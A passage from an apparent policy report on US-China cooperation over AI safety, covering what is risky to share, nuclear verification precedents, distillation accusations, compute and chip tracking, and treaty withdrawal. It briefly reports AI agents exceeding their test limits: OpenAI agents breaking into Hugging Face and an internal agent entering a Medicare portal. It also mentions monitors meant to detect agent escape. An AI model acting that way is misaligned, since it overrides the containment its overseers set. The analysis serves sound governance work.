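| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

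The ratings are expert judgements, and some of the experts work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety and so favours cooperation. The ratings cover only the risks of sharing, not its benefits. Protocols get the lowest risk ratings partly because they mostly consist of what everyone already knows, which also limits how much a rival could learn about safety from them.

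#### Why verification and protocols do best

Verification is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it only has to confirm a claim. Chinese inspectors who tried to discover what data an American company had used to train a model might learn a valuable secret, but they would learn much less if both sides already had the dataset and the inspectors only confirmed that the company had used it. The Open Skies Treaty limited observation in a similar way. Countries let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the host country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own aircraft.

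A partner in such research could secretly build a flaw into the tools and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Checks built into AI chips would be harder to develop jointly, because the work might require detailed knowledge of hardware that the US government bars companies from selling to China.

Protocols could include a common definition of an AI incident, which the channel between Washington and Beijing still lacks, or standards for protecting model weights from theft. On the Chinese side, negotiators could start from the voluntary safety commitments that 17 companies signed in 2024. The main danger is political abuse of standard-setting. Chinese companies and officials have promoted technical standards that suit them at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and China has then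 imposed these standards on foreign companies in its market. However, Bucknall and colleagues consider such abuse the exception.

#### Why shared computers are riskier

The risk of sharing infrastructure depends on what the countries share. Sharing software for testing models, such as Inspect from Britain's safety institute, reveals little. A joint computing centre would be riskier, because a partner could use it to build something dangerous or tamper with the equipment. But each country could watch what the other did there, so neither could easily gain a secret advantage.

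#### Why tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share

To find out how much harm a model could do, testers must get the best performance they can from it, and their techniques may also make it more useful. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions. Some developers now build that instruction into their products.

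The test questions can be sensitive too. A good test of whether a model could help make a virus would show a rival which steps American experts consider hardest. It would also give a developer who wanted such a model a way to measure progress.

Sharing the questions could also make the test useless. If Chinese developers trained their models on the questions from CAISI's private programming test, the US government would lose one of its best ways of measuring how far behind China is.

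Rivals could still work together on tests that don't raise these problems, such as tests for false or biased answers, or on statistical methods for making any test more reliable. Early experiments suggest that outsiders can run a test in a secure computing environment without revealing the test's contents. The technique is new, but it might eventually allow some cooperation on sensitive tests.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

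President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. American officials wanted the Soviets to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a nuclear war. That December John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department lawyer, described the locks in a public speech. The early devices were essentially combination locks and, as Bucknall and colleagues note, simple enough to share.

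American designers later put the locks deep inside the warhead, where they were harder to explain without revealing its design. AI safety measures differ in the same way. A rule requiring two people to approve a test agent's internet access is like an early lock, because it works with any model. A training method that makes a model more obedient is more like a later lock, because it is part of how developers build the model.

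Personal contacts mattered too. RAND argues that earlier exchanges between experts helped the United States share the locks with the Soviet Union, and that a lack of them hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. American and Chinese nuclear scientists did begin exchanges in 1994, including on how to secure and track nuclear material, but these ended in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

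### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it by the late 1980s. American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance, while the Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

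The two governments tried the methods together in 1988. Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August to measure an American explosion, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. By June 1990 the governments had agreed on detailed verification rules, and the treaty took effect that December. The rules let the host install equipment to block signals that the cables might pick up and that revealed something about a bomb's design.

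The scientists had to agree on how to measure one number, and neither side had to explain how its bombs worked. In an equivalent experiment for AI, each country could measure the computing power the other used to train an unimportant model. But in 1988 the two governments already had a limit they wanted to check. The United States and China have no such limit on AI, so they have less reason to let foreign scientists into their data centres.

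### RAND's more cautious advice

RAND recommends that the United States talk to Chinese experts but generally avoid cooperating on technical matters. It suggests discussing risk management, the definition of red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. Americans might learn more than they teach on some of these subjects. When RAND gave this advice in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how to do it.

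This agrees with the favourable rating for protocols but leaves less room for joint verification research. Avoiding all technical work on verification seems too cautious. A better way of measuring computing power would teach China little about making a stronger model, and both countries would have to trust the method before using it in an agreement.

RAND's caution is more convincing for research on training models to behave safely. Bucknall and colleagues don't assess this work, although it may matter most for preventing loss of control. But they think rivals could, at fairly low risk, compare ways of testing the systems that monitor AI agents. That could help each side notice when an agent had escaped, without revealing how it trained its agents.

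### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying the abilities of American models. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies had sent millions of requests to models such as Claude and GPT since late 2024 and trained their own models on the answers. The agencies write that the companies hid behind networks of intermediaries to get around American restrictions, and that this distillation made developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper. They also think the Chinese government probably knew.

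China called the accusation "groundless", The Straits Times reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints, which gives the accusation some support, but both compete with the companies they accused. The practice isn't limited to Chinese companies. Engadget reported in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

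The American account also gets dates wrong. NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions of V3. The mistake is a reason to want more evidence before accepting every detail, though it doesn't show that the accusation is false.

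If the accusation is broadly true, Chinese companies have learned far more from using American models than they could learn from a shared incident standard, which weakens the case against sharing protocols. It also adds a reason not to give Chinese testers access to unreleased American models, because the testers could collect the models' answers for distillation.

The countermeasures could also interfere with honest testing. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A Chinese researcher who sent thousands of questions to an American model to test its safety might look like a distiller, receive altered answers and misjudge the model.

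### What Bessent's exchange could include

Treasury Secretary Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices would also cover ways of keeping humans in command of the technology, The Straits Times reported. The plan could mean almost anything from a checklist to a joint test of an unreleased model. The two governments could sort the possibilities roughly as follows, from the easiest to share to the hardest:

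1. **Procedures.** Each side explains which dangers its developers test for, when they test, and who can stop a release.
2. **Containment.** They compare general ways to keep an agent from reaching the internet during a test, without describing any particular laboratory's defences.
3. **Reliability.** They discuss how often to repeat a test, and how to tell whether a model has seen the questions before.
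4. **Dangerous tests.** They share questions about viruses or hacking, or techniques for getting the strongest performance from a model.
5. **Access.** One country's testers examine the other's unreleased models.

The United States could begin with the first three at fairly low risk. Containment may be the most valuable. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and if a Chinese developer made a similar mistake, its agent might damage an American company. Americans would benefit from better containment in China even if they learned nothing in return. The exchange should also cover agents that a company uses only internally and may never plan to release, like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

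The American and Chinese governments both want to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models. In May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices for doing so, according to The Daily Signal. But American companies look for suspicious accounts and unusual patterns of use to catch distillers, and they would probably use similar methods to catch criminals. If they explained those methods in detail, they might help Chinese companies avoid detection. They could more safely share warnings about particular criminal groups.

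The companies would have to take part, because they do much of the testing and know best where it fails. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told The Straits Times that the plans for the alert system lacked a key element, private-sector involvement. Leaving companies out could also limit an exchange on testing. The Chinese companies with the most relevant experience include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. American companies may be reluctant to help them while the US government accuses them of theft.

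## Whether an AI agreement could be checked

A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look alike, which contributed to the failure of the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, and malware has no outward sign. Training a frontier model is easier to notice because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could therefore find most of the places where a country might be training one, but they would find it much harder to establish what the country was training there or whether the model was dangerous.

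### How big a training run is

Four assumptions are enough for a rough estimate:

- The run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the level at which President Biden's order required developers to report their work.
- Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.
- The run lasts 100 days.
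- Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

Dividing the operations by the speed gives 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 14.5 million chip-days, or 145,000 chips working for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips draw about 200 megawatts, which is more than the average power use of 150,000 American homes.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, a twentieth of that size. The assumptions could therefore be well off without changing the conclusion. A developer willing to wait 300 days would need only 48,000 chips and 68 megawatts, but the site would still be easy for satellites to find.

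### Why training gets easier to hide

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same capability needs a third of the chips a year later:

| Years from now | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | 203 MW |
| 1 | 48,000 | 68 MW |
| 2 | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| 3 | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |

At this rate the run falls below 10 megawatts in a little under three years. If efficiency only doubled each year, it would take a little over four.

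Without a treaty, the largest training runs would probably stay large, because developers would spend the savings on better models. If a treaty set a fixed ceiling on the size of runs, the best legal model would improve more slowly, and secretly exceeding the ceiling would become cheaper. Negotiators could lower the ceiling every year, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller sites.

The strictest proposals would ban some training runs that are too small for satellites to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. By the same arithmetic, a run of that size needs only about 290 chips for 100 days and 0.4 megawatts of power. The treaty would therefore depend on tracking almost every advanced chip.

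Distillation also makes cheating harder to detect, because a developer can reach much of the same ability with a training run that may be too small to notice. Many models also give better answers if they use more computation on each question, so a developer could keep its training under the ceiling and make up some of the difference when the model is used. A limit on training alone would not catch this, but a limit on the number of chips a country runs would catch some of it.

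### The main methods

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | That a large data centre exists | What the data centre computes | Yes, and satellites have long served arms control |
| Chip accounting | Who owns most AI chips | Where every chip is | Partly, by researchers using public data |
| Inspection | That the declared chips are there | What they did before the visit | Yes, for nuclear and chemical weapons |
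| Reports from chips or attached devices | How much computing took place, and perhaps what kind | Anything about undeclared chips | Not between rival states |
| Staff reports and interviews | A violation that somebody reveals | That silence means compliance | Yes, in other fields |
| Evaluators inside companies | How a developer tests and contains its models | Whether a secret laboratory exists | Not by a rival's evaluators |

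#### Finding hidden chips

Analysts can identify large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs cooling towers or large chillers, which stand out beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller that hospitals and supermarkets have, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study. Its software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a government could disguise a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could then rule out a hidden one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips would finish the run in 145 days. A site with 10,000 chips would need four years if it started today, but about five months if it started two years from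 now.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Inspectors could use them to choose which sites to visit, but not to establish what a site is used for. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 megawatts, and so do many smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines.

Chip accounting starts at the factory instead. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could record each new chip and follow it to a data centre. Older chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is roughly seven times as many as the run needs, although the missing chips are unlikely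 to be in one place.

Accounting for chips will also get harder if China makes more of its own. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while it tried to build its own supply, The Straits Times reported. He thinks China is many years behind. Still, inspectors would eventually need access to Chinese chip factories as well as TSMC's, and Beijing might see inspections as a way for rivals to learn how far behind it was.

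*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments use chip export controls to test verification methods before relying on them in an AI agreement. It rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established, but audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer as novel.

#### Checking what known chips do

Nuclear inspectors could often settle a question with a measurement. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test for whether a system will do harm. A power meter can help show that a developer kept under a computing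 limit, but it can't show that the resulting model is safe.

Visits are the readiest method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as possible now, but points out that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who walks through a data centre also sees only racks and cables. To find out what the chips have been doing, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a procedure that would work roughly like this:

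1. The developer declares what it trained and keeps the code, the data and snapshots of the model at regular intervals.
2. Inspectors choose random stretches of the training and repeat them on chips they trust, in a secure room so that nobody can carry off the model.
3. They check whether their results roughly match the next snapshot.
4. They use power meters to estimate the total computing done, and ask what accounts for any excess over the declared amount.

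The fourth step needs accurate meters. A country with two million AI chips gets 200 million chip-days of work from them in 100 days. A secret training run of 14.5 million chip-days would be about 7% of that total, which meters might detect. If efficiency tripled over a year, the same training would take only 2.4%, which could easily fall within the measurement error. A cheat might also invent records of training that never happened, and researchers haven't fully worked out how to catch that.

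AI chips could instead keep records of their own work. This would give inspectors the most detail, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to trust a chip from an American company, and vice versa. Many existing chips might also need replacing. Devices attached from outside avoid some of these problems. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. These recordings would provide evidence only about declared sites.

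Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. But they say that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices these checks would use. If the United States and China signed a treaty now, they would have to rely mostly on satellites, visits and people.

#### People who know

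A defector revealed the Soviet biological programme, and an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. AI projects also involve many people who could report a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%.

That is probably too optimistic for a state that screens and watches its staff, as the long-hidden Soviet programme shows. AI could also reduce the number of possible informants. With 20 people on the project instead of 287, the chance falls to 18%.

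Baker and colleagues suggest protecting and paying informants, and giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors. These measures need little new technology, so governments could adopt them quickly. However, China and the United States would both have to let foreign officials question their engineers.

The evaluators that Amodei wants inside companies could see much more than a visiting inspector, including failed tests and incidents that never became public. They would be especially useful for loss of control, which leaves no sign that a satellite could detect. But evaluators chosen by an American company wouldn't reassure Beijing much. The START treaty is a closer precedent, since it let each side keep inspectors permanently at certain sites, where they could check any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. An evaluator with access to a rival's unreleased models would learn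 much more than those inspectors could.

Some promises can hardly be checked by any of these methods. TechRadar notes that neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how their understanding on military AI would work. Counting chips wouldn't help, because the same drone can attack with or without human approval. Even a complete record might show that an officer pressed a button but not whether the officer had time to think.

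### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

People who want an international inspectorate often take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. American and British institutes test frontier models by agreement with the companies, and he asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) also cite the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent. Ahmet Üzümcü has experience of international weapons inspections because he used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

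Accascina is right that countries without frontier developers have little independent information. An agency could give them some, even if it had no power to stop anyone. Most of the objections are about whether it could do more than that.

The IAEA can inspect but can't punish. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the agency found Iran in breach of its obligations and reported the matter to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations led to a deal in 2015, but the United States left it three years later. When the OPCW found that Syria had broken the chemical weapons treaty, Russia blocked stronger measures in the Council. An AI agency that depended on the Council would be weaker still, because the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

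The agency's rules also treat countries unequally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to offer. If an AI agency copied this arrangement, it would inspect almost every country except the two that build frontier models. In *Time to Act*, Wallin and Reddie (2023) object to a design that divides countries into "haves" and "have nots" from the start, and prefer to build on existing standards bodies. However, they admire the IAEA's system for exchanging urgent messages about nuclear accidents, which has users in more than 150 countries and could be a model for the AI incident channel.

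Critics also doubt that AI is enough like uranium for inspections to work the same way. According to Minval Politika's account of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, inspectors can track nuclear material much more easily than the components of AI. Chips are easier to track than finished models, but the number needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas a bomb needs roughly as much uranium today as it did in 1970.

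Older agreements offer some guidance for designing one on AI. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare the IAEA, the OPCW, START, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate their export controls. They conclude that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks, though five cases are too few to prove this.

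The Wassenaar Arrangement's difficulty in updating its rules may matter even more for AI. Its members decide by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the lists of controlled goods. An AI treaty would have to revise its computing limit often, perhaps every year, and a member that preferred an outdated limit could block the change in the same way. Letting a technical body lower the limit within agreed bounds would avoid this, though governments would have to give up some control over a rule that binds them.

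START is the better model for the United States and China, because each side inspected the other and neither depended on an agency's votes. An agency with wider membership could still serve other countries. Like the IAEA, it might reserve some board seats for the most advanced countries, which would partly address Trump's worry about being outvoted.

### What happens when a country leaves

Countries can leave most treaties, and an AI agreement that nobody could leave would attract few members. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between China and the NATO countries that would cap AI training. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because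 of "extraordinary events", after giving four months' notice.

Several older treaties have a similar clause, which usually allows a country to leave if it decides that events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests".

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936 |
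| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members don't recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody has left |
| START, 1991 | Six months | Neither side used the clause |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
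| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year | The United States has left twice |

Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.

He chose four months' notice because the fastest builders have taken about that long to complete a frontier data centre. He is thinking of a country outside the treaty that suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up, so that members need time to stay ahead of it. This reasoning doesn't fit the more worrying case, in which the United States or China leaves. Both already have large data centres, and either could begin training on the day the notice expired. If training took 100 days, the other country would have about seven months from the announcement until the new model existed, which gives it some warning but not much time to prepare defences.

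A country can also stop cooperating without leaving a treaty. Russia ended inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both sides said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could send inspectors to check. This would be worse for an AI treaty, because a country can train a new model much faster than it can build hundreds of missiles. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach. The other members could then respond without first proving that secret training was taking place.

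Finke doesn't say what the other parties should do if they consider a withdrawal illegitimate, as many did with North Korea's. Omitting the exit clause wouldn't solve this. International law generally forbids a country to leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the other parties agree, but a government determined to leave may ignore the law.

Some researchers propose making it physically harder to leave an agreement. Members would hold digital keys to one another's AI chips, so any member could stop the others' training by withholding its key. Finke hopes for something like this but doesn't assume it. Governments would probably resist, because the United States, for example, would be giving China the means to turn off American data centres, possibly during a war.
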